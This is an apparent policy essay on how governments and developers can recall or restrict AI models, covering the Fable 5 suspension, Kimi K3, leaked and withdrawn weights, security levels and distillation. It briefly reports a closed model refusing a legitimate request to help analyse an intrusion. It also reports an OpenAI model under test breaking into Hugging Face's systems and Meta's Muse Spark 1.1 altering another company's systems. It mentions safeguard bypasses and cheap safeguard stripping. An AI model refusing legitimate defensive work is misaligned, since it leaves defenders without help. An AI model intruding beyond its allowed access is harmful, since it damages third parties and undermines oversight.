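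There is a good argument for acting first. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case as an export lawyer would: if officials conclude that a bypass could give foreigners access to dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the possible export and settle the technical merits afterwards. Giving customers long notice would also give anyone who wanted to misuse the model time to do so before it closed. And a suspension is reversible, so an authority can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need.

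That argument justifies the first day of the suspension better than the eighteenth. Once the government had Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, it could check the results, so the possibility of a mistake was no longer a good enough reason to continue the suspension. Commerce gave no public deadline for reaching a conclusion.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had described its product as a munition so often that a government eventually believed it. Commerce did have reason to consider Anthropic's warnings as evidence. But the warnings were about Mythos's abilities, and Anthropic argued that the bypass had not exposed those abilities.

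### Dependent users and the pull of open models

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses could lose a service even if all their staff were American, especially if they had set their software to switch to the newest model automatically. The firm advised them to find every internal tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and redirect it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

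The shutdown could have done much more damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers had probably built anything that depended on it alone, and Anthropic's older models were still available as substitutes. A shutdown after three years, with many customers dependent on the model, would be a harder test of a regulator's willingness to use the power.

The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it with very few conditions. Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret the release as a response to the order, because Z.ai advertised borderless access and the option to run the model on customers' own hardware. They describe two similar responses. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese developer Sakana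 promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from export-control risk.

The order may have changed when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or how the company advertised it, but the model must already have been nearly finished, because models like it take a long time to develop. The June suspension also can't explain customers' move towards open models, which was already under way. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

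A customer who fears another sudden shutdown still has a reason to choose a model that no government can switch off, and even the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged its customers to use open weights to "control their fate". Each recall that looks arbitrary makes hosted models less attractive, and the customers who leave move to models that the regulator can't recall. This becomes a bigger problem for the regulator as open models catch up with hosted ones and become more dangerous.

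### A statute or a letter

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the restoration, the company asked for legal rules that would apply equally to every leading developer.

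Anthropic is also drafting a scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this would give a regulator a definite standard to apply, but developers have an obvious interest in setting a high threshold for recalls.

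The security case for the letter is mainly about speed, since Congress may take years to pass a statute and an agency can take weeks to follow a careful procedure. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. At the July hearing, Kessler doubted that more regulation would improve national security and pointed instead to a 2 June executive order that lets developers volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

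Members of both parties had doubts about relying on this combination. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before increasing its enforcement funding.

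A regulator can act quickly and still follow a fair procedure, at least for a hosted model. A statute could let an agency suspend access immediately on limited evidence, then require written reasons within a few days and end the suspension automatically if the agency failed to give them. It could also state what a developer must show to get permission back. The June letter had no expiry date, and Anthropic had to negotiate to restore service without a published test to pass.

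## Kimi K3: what a government can still do after weights are public

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic, an American company, could switch off every working copy. Five weeks later, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which no American official could stop. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. People could use it only as a hosted model until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights and anyone with enough disk space could keep a copy.

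According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see), at roughly 40% lower cost.

In the eleven days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, only Moonshot could recall the model, and only the Chinese government could order it to. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open weights. Moonshot published the weights three days later.

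### What Washington considered and what it did

US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which Moonshot denied, and discussed many restrictions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists export controls, an emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and compulsory disclosure. Export controls are a puzzling choice because American companies would be importing the models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and "Entity List designations". American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Uren thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies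 to the list.

By mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. It took narrower steps. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres took effect. The next day AsiaOne published a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), that officials had discussed making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

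None of these measures bans K3. At the start of December 2026, a private American company could still lawfully download it, run it and build a product on it.

### A review that leaves out open weights

The administration runs a voluntary safety review of new AI models but has published little about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying. When officials talked of restricting Chinese models, the chip maker Nvidia and a new startup group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned to defend open models generally. MacCarthy agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from testing.

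Meta's plans show how odd the exemption is. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights should not exempt the newer model from the testing its predecessor needed. If anything, the newer model needs more testing, because Meta could not add a classifier to copies that people had already downloaded, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 after its release.

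Some people defend the exemption by arguing that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, in some cases within minutes. MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through distillation or further training. But a host that notices such training on its own machines can close the account, which weakens this reply. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards and measure what the model does without them.

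Reviewers can also finish an evaluation before a model's weights are public. In the week before Moonshot published K3's weights, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a joint evaluation that found the model's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. If the result had been alarming, neither government could have delayed publication, but both would have had a few days to warn likely targets.

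On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary accord does not bind a developer in Beijing that hasn't joined it.

### How many people can run a copy

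Anyone can store K3, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Suppose that an operator rounds each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which saves space at some cost in quality. The weights then fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

AI models run on specialised processors called accelerators, and a common type has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the 1,400 gigabytes of weights therefore takes at least 18 such accelerators. The operator also needs working memory for the conversation so far and for intermediate results. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic installation would be three servers, which would leave 520 gigabytes for working memory. A user could manage with fewer accelerators by keeping some of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model would run much more slowly.

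Solaiman and colleagues estimate that eleven H100 processors cost $300,000, or about $27,000 each. At that price, 18 would cost about $490,000. Few individuals could pay this, but many companies, universities, governments and successful criminal groups could.

Renting the hardware costs far less than buying it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts the rent of Nvidia's newer B300 accelerator at $7.19 an hour in late November. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one server of eight can hold the 4-bit version of K3 with plenty of room to spare. Renting that server would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. K3 needs too much memory to run on a home computer, but anyone with a few thousand dollars and a cloud account can run a private copy for a weekend, and no licensing authority could list everyone who can do so.

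The barrier is also falling, because smaller models are catching up with larger ones:

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte accelerators, before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 5 |
| A hypothetical small derivative | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 |

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4 in November, four months after K3's weights came out. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, a user can now get abilities like K3's from five accelerators.

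People can also make smaller models from K3. A company with enough hardware can run the full model, train a small one on its outputs and publish the result. Only that company has to pay for the large machines. Everyone else can run the small model, which will usually keep only some of K3's abilities.

The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. The new American rule may lower it further for everyone outside China, since Asian data centres are looking for customers to replace Chinese ones.

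### Cloud companies and download sites

Because K3 needs so much hardware, many users will rely on a cloud company. Some will buy access to a copy that the company runs, and others will rent machines and load the weights themselves. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a Commerce Department programme for information and communications technology that could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. As precedents, the department prohibited the products of one Russian company, the antivirus maker Kaspersky, in 2024, and a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, in January 2025.

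A similar rule for AI would cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and through them ordinary business customers. Airbnb, for instance, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. The rule would not cover anyone who uses their own servers or a foreign cloud account. It might also fail to stop a customer who rents bare servers from an American company and loads K3 under another name, unless the company inspects what its customers run.

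Moonshot has a similar power as a private company. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3. Moonshot can use this kind of conditional licence against a large cloud company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is of little use against somebody who intends to break the law anyway.

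A ban could also cover Hugging Face and other American download sites. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy responds that governments also outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material without expecting everyone to obey, and that a ban would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web.

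Banning Kimi K3 after its weights are public would probably greatly reduce the number of people who use it. That would be well worth doing for harms that grow with the number of users, such as routine fraud. But for a harm that one determined group could cause alone, the few people who still found a copy might account for nearly all the risk.

### Government buyers and companies that deploy the model

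The government has already used its purchasing power against DeepSeek. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the October order covers both DeepSeek's own products and third-party services built with its technology. The order relies on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Such an order applies to agencies and their suppliers, but it may also discourage other use, because a software company that hopes for federal customers will want to avoid building a separate version for them.

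Two bills in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from a list of companies that includes Moonshot. This ban would also cover derivatives, including models made by distillation or by merging several models.

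To apply the derivatives clause, officials would have to find out which models each product is based on. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a customer would not learn this by using it. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, but the committees warn that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating equipment. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products.

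Liability, by contrast, does not require control over the weights. If a company deploys K3 and the model injures a customer, a court could make the company pay, regardless of who trained the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also focuses on the firms that provide access to models. These firms can test a model before using it and correct some of its faults. Thomson Reuters, for example, says it "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen for its own use.

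A regulator would first need to know who these firms are. Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer, so payments to developers are a poor measure of use, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. The disclosure rule that officials discussed in November would identify some of these firms.

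Even a willing company may need time to obey. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. Liability has little effect on people who mean to do harm, since they hide their identity or have nothing worth suing for.

### Sanctions and chips

Sanctions could cut Moonshot, K3's developer, off from American suppliers, customers and investors, and the threat of sanctions might persuade another company not to publish its next model. They would not affect copies of K3 that other people have already downloaded.

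An Entity List designation alone doesn't seem to keep even Americans away from a developer's models. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, which is already on the list. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was adopted faster than any other model that the American hosting company Vercel tracked in 2026. The list restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, and a person downloading free weights sends it almost nothing. An emergency order forbidding transactions with the company could restrict more, but it would still only stop people who obey American law.

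Chip controls mainly affect the next model. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told the Business Times. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Longer intervals give defenders more time to prepare for each new model. But the November rule targets Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing, so a small group elsewhere can still rent one server and run K3.

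### Which harm to worry about

Apart from chip controls, these measures work mostly through organisations that would rather obey than lose business, so they are suited to preventing harms that those organisations suffer themselves or pass on to their customers. For example, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An American company that stops using such a model also stops the harm to its own software.

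In the statement of 27 July, the primary concern of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes its models. His secondary concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about that, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He therefore favours controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory testing before release, all of which apply before the weights are public.

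The companies that wrote to Washington were more worried about losing access. The Little Tech Association organised a letter from 179 startups on 22 July, and according to Huxiu, nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their own letter on 24 July. The signers of that letter accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they oppose a ban, partly because defenders need capable models too.

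An OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused, apparently treating the request as hacking, so Hugging Face did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A closed model's safeguards can therefore obstruct a defender in an emergency. A host could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, though a company under attack may not have applied in time.

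David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, drew a different lesson from K3 and objected to the push for federal agencies to approve American models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. Fortune (2026) reported that by August he was also calling Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily meet.

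Sacks is right that refusing permission to an American open model achieves little if an equally capable Chinese one appears the same month. But the joint evaluation found K3's cyber abilities well below the frontier, so in July a restriction on the strongest American models could still deny attackers cyber abilities that K3 lacked.

A fourth proposal, in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require every highly capable model, open or closed and from any country, to pass tests for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. The government could withdraw a model from the market if later tests revealed a flaw. China would have little basis for objecting to the principle, since it already requires developers to get approval before they offer a model to its public, though it tests for political content.

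This would be a form of staged approval in which the government could revoke approval but only partly recall the model. American hosts and businesses would stop using a model that lost its approval, while private and foreign copies would keep running. MacCarthy accepts that offshore users are the real enforcement problem. He hopes for cooperation with China and says a market condition would give Beijing a reason to take part. The scheme would also need a rule for derivatives, since a company that retrains an approved model is no longer using the one that passed.

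*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes starting with published tests and voluntary standards, which could become conditions of federal contracts before any wider restriction. It estimates that $60 million a year would be enough for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models regularly. A ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, so more of them might respect restrictions reached by this slower route.

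### Does a published model become harmless with age?

A supporter of open release might answer that none of this will matter for long, because models improve so quickly that K3 will soon be obsolete and few people will bother to misuse it.

Kimi K3 will fall in the rankings, but it will keep its current abilities. If a model can write a working attack on a certain program today, the same file can still do so in five years. Users can also improve the model by training it further or connecting it to better tools.

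In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The leading developers had already passed that level, but only five months earlier Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House committees, which describe the Zhipu finding, add that anyone can strip the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

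Attackers don't need the best model. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. NIST, the US standards institute, had identified Zhipu's model, not DeepSeek's, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

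The objection is stronger if it is about defences. As newer models find software flaws and companies fix them, an old model has fewer targets. The illustrative calculation put the limit for publishing a model at a 3.2% chance that the model is harmful, assuming that benefit and harm both stay level for ten years. If both shrink at the same rate as people move to newer models, the limit is still 3.2%. If better defences halve the harm each year while the benefit falls by only a tenth a year, the limit rises to 9.8%. But honest users may leave quickly while attackers keep the old model because nobody monitors it. If the benefit then halves each year and the harm falls by only a tenth a year, the limit drops to 1.0%.

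Which of these is closest to the truth depends on the kind of harm. Software companies can send out a fix within days, although many customers install it late or never. Defences against a new virus take years to build, so a model that could help someone make such a virus would stay dangerous long after better models had overtaken it.

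## Leaked, withdrawn and stolen weights

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on purpose. Other developers have lost control of weights meant for only a few people, or have published a model and then changed their minds. Four cases from 2023 and 2024 involve models much weaker than K3, but a file spreads the same way whatever the model can do.

### Two leaks: LLaMA and Miqu

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to switch off. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

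Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a contractor for the company told GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. The contractor said that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

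Meta based its claim on copyright. One critic drafted a reply arguing that copyright doesn't cover weights because they come from calculation, not creative expression. GitHub acted without waiting for a court to settle that question, but its action had no effect on BitTorrent. In June two US senators told Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The following month Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

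The French developer Mistral used Llama 2 to build a model quickly for a few early customers. In January 2024 a copy of that model spread through 4chan under the name Miqu. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post that Dataconomy reproduces, and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of the customers. The leaked copy was quantised, which VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* explains as making a model smaller by replacing some long numbers with shorter ones. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the copy still equalled or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most early tests.

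The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company identify whose copy leaked. Mistral could use the watermark to hold a customer responsible, but not to disable the file. Mensch commented on the download page that the uploader "might consider attribution".

Mistral presumably knew every organisation it had given the weights to, but it lost control of them when one employee at one of those organisations leaked them. Anthropic avoided this risk in June 2026, when it let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 without sending them the weights.

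### Two withdrawals: WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a language model built on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft's rules required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before release, according to an employee cited in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output. The team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process well.

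By then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. At least one company that ran open models for customers, OctoAI, also had a copy. It had only just launched WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew the model, and it then ran its own toxicity tests, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

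Microsoft couldn't recall the copies of WizardLM-2 that people had downloaded. It probably couldn't revoke permission to use them either, because it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants its permissions irrevocably. With a hosted model, it could have switched off access until it had run the missing test.

The American company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in October 2022. Stability AI, which had funded the work, soon asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Stability AI later took back the request in the Hugging Face discussion thread about it, *Legal issue(s)*. Runway withdrew the model itself almost two years after publishing it.

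In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION's index of online images, used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators, contained links to sexual images of children. They also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit imagery. LAION took the index down at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

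Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway said only that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained.

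Cleaning the index worked for future training, but it didn't change models already trained on the old version. Runway's removal of its model also left copies elsewhere untouched. Within about a week, somebody had put the model back on Hugging Face under a new account. In November 2025, that account's page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads over the previous month. That figure includes automatic downloads by software, so the number of people was smaller, but the model was plainly still in heavy use. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another copy, still online in July 2026, as an archive of the page Runway took down.

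### What the takedowns achieved

The removals did make the models less convenient to get. In aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a Hugging Face user who wanted to train Stable Diffusion further found a dead link, assumed their permission had lapsed and asked the site to restore it. Another user replied with the address of the new copy. The first user had to post on the forum and wait for an answer, and someone less persistent might have given up or used a newer model.

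Even a quick takedown can fail if people are watching for the release. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours, but that was too late because a prominent announcement had people waiting for it.

Legal threats had more effect on businesses. LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, so a company that built a product on the leaked files would have risked a lawsuit from Meta. RedPajama is good evidence that companies took this risk seriously. The American company Together announced the project in April 2023 to recreate LLaMA's training data so that people could train a similar model and use it commercially. Together would have had little reason to pay for this if businesses had felt free to use the leak. The project also shows the limit of the threat, because companies had lawful substitutes within months.

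Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence allowed commercial use and redistribution, so Runway's removal of the model gave businesses much less reason to stop using it. A year later, DeepInfra was still advertising hosted access on its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page. Runway's decision to stop distributing the model bound only Runway, so a regulator that wanted commercial hosts to drop it would have had to order them to.

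Having fewer businesses and casual users run the model would only slightly reduce the harm that worried Stanford's researchers. A person who wants to make abuse images has a strong reason to keep an old copy and can run it at home without anyone's permission.

### Security levels as a licence condition

Since recall depends on custody, an authority should make custody a condition of the licence. "Keep the weights secure" is too vague to inspect. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually be able to stop:

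| Security level | Attacker | Approximate limit of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
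| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. In setting budgets for attackers, RAND assumed that people would do most of the work. AI models can now do a good deal of skilled hacking, so an attacker with $1 million can probably achieve more today than RAND allowed for.

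Developers have said which attackers they plan for, but have said less about whether their defences would stop them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened security against criminal groups and other sophisticated attackers outside government. Its target excluded the most capable states and sophisticated insiders. That is close to RAND's level 3, but covers fewer insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends about level 2 for a model that could give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for future models, and Google DeepMind did not say it had met them.

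Both companies have released far more capable models since those statements, so their 2025 security is a poor guide to what they need now. A licence could require a stated security level for each model and a test in which outsiders try to break in. The authority would then need to decide which level is high enough. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, level 3 might keep the weights from the people most likely to use them that way, but it would not stop a foreign government that wanted a military advantage.

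The condition has to cover everyone who holds a copy, including customers and cloud partners. Mistral's Miqu model leaked through a customer, which even excellent security at Mistral's own offices could not have prevented. RAND recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, which also gives inspectors fewer places to visit. No security level would have stopped the release of WizardLM-2, because Microsoft's own researchers published it openly and by mistake. To prevent such a release, a developer needs a technical block on publishing that only the safety board can lift.

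### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. They evidently did not count leaks such as LLaMA's, which happened after the developer had given copies to outsiders.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for nuclear fuel, because copying leaves nothing missing. A developer that discovers a theft also has reasons to keep quiet, since the news would alarm its customers and investors. Nobody outside the companies can say whether any thefts have happened. The 20% chance of an escaped copy in the worked example was invented, and there is no measured figure to replace it.

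### What a licence can require after a theft

The authority can't recover the stolen copy, but it can require the developer to report the theft, investigate it and have the model reassessed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for a first report within five days after a developer learns of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows 15 days for most incidents, and a theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Hospitals and power companies need to know about a stolen hacking model before anyone uses it against them, so a report triggered by death or injury comes far too late to warn them.

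An investigation should establish what the thief copied and when. A thief with the weights of a finished model can run it at once, while one with an early training version may have a much weaker model. Investigators should also check which other models were on the same systems and whether the thief can still get in.

After a theft, the developer should reassess the model as if it were public. It should test the model with the safeguards removed, because a thief can remove them. It should also assume that anyone might end up using the model, because the authority cannot watch the thief, who could sell or publish the file at any time. This assumption is pessimistic at first, since the thief may keep the only stolen copy for years.

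Even if the reassessed model would be too dangerous to publish, ordering the host to switch off the original makes sense only if the hosted version itself adds danger, or if the intruder still has access and could alter it. Otherwise a shutdown would stop only honest customers, including those who use the model for defence. The authority would do better to warn likely targets, help them prepare and refuse to approve the developer's next model until the developer has repaired its security.

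If a developer automatically lost its licence when it reported a theft, it would have a reason not to look for one. The authority should punish a developer more severely for concealing a theft than for suffering one, and most severely for ignoring the agreed security level.

### Distillation: copying abilities without the files

A rival can also acquire many of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's replies. The rival doesn't need to steal the weights, which stay on the host's machines.

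In March 2023, Stanford researchers had a hosted OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and replies, and then trained the smallest version of LLaMA on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost under $600 in total. In a small blind comparison, people preferred its replies about as often as those of the OpenAI model. The researchers took their public demo offline after about a week because of the cost and because Alpaca stated falsehoods, but the examples and the training code stayed online.

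Anthropic says that Chinese companies have done this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). In June it accused Alibaba alone of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts in under three months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The average rose from roughly 670 exchanges per account to about 1,160, which is still few enough over those months for each account to look like an ordinary busy customer.

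Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them, but it also has the account records. Alibaba did not reply to questions from Chen and Zhang (2026) about the June claim. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

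Tian is right that distillation is common. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In a July post quoted by Axios, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, praised "legitimate AI distillation" but objected to large-scale, covert copying of proprietary American technology.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI turned these complaints into a formal warning. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies hid their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers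 and a grey market of intermediaries, and switched routes automatically when a host blocked one. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew.

The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used, but some entries are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of its sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain this. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may use. These oddities are a reason not to rely on every entry, but they don't refute the main accusation.

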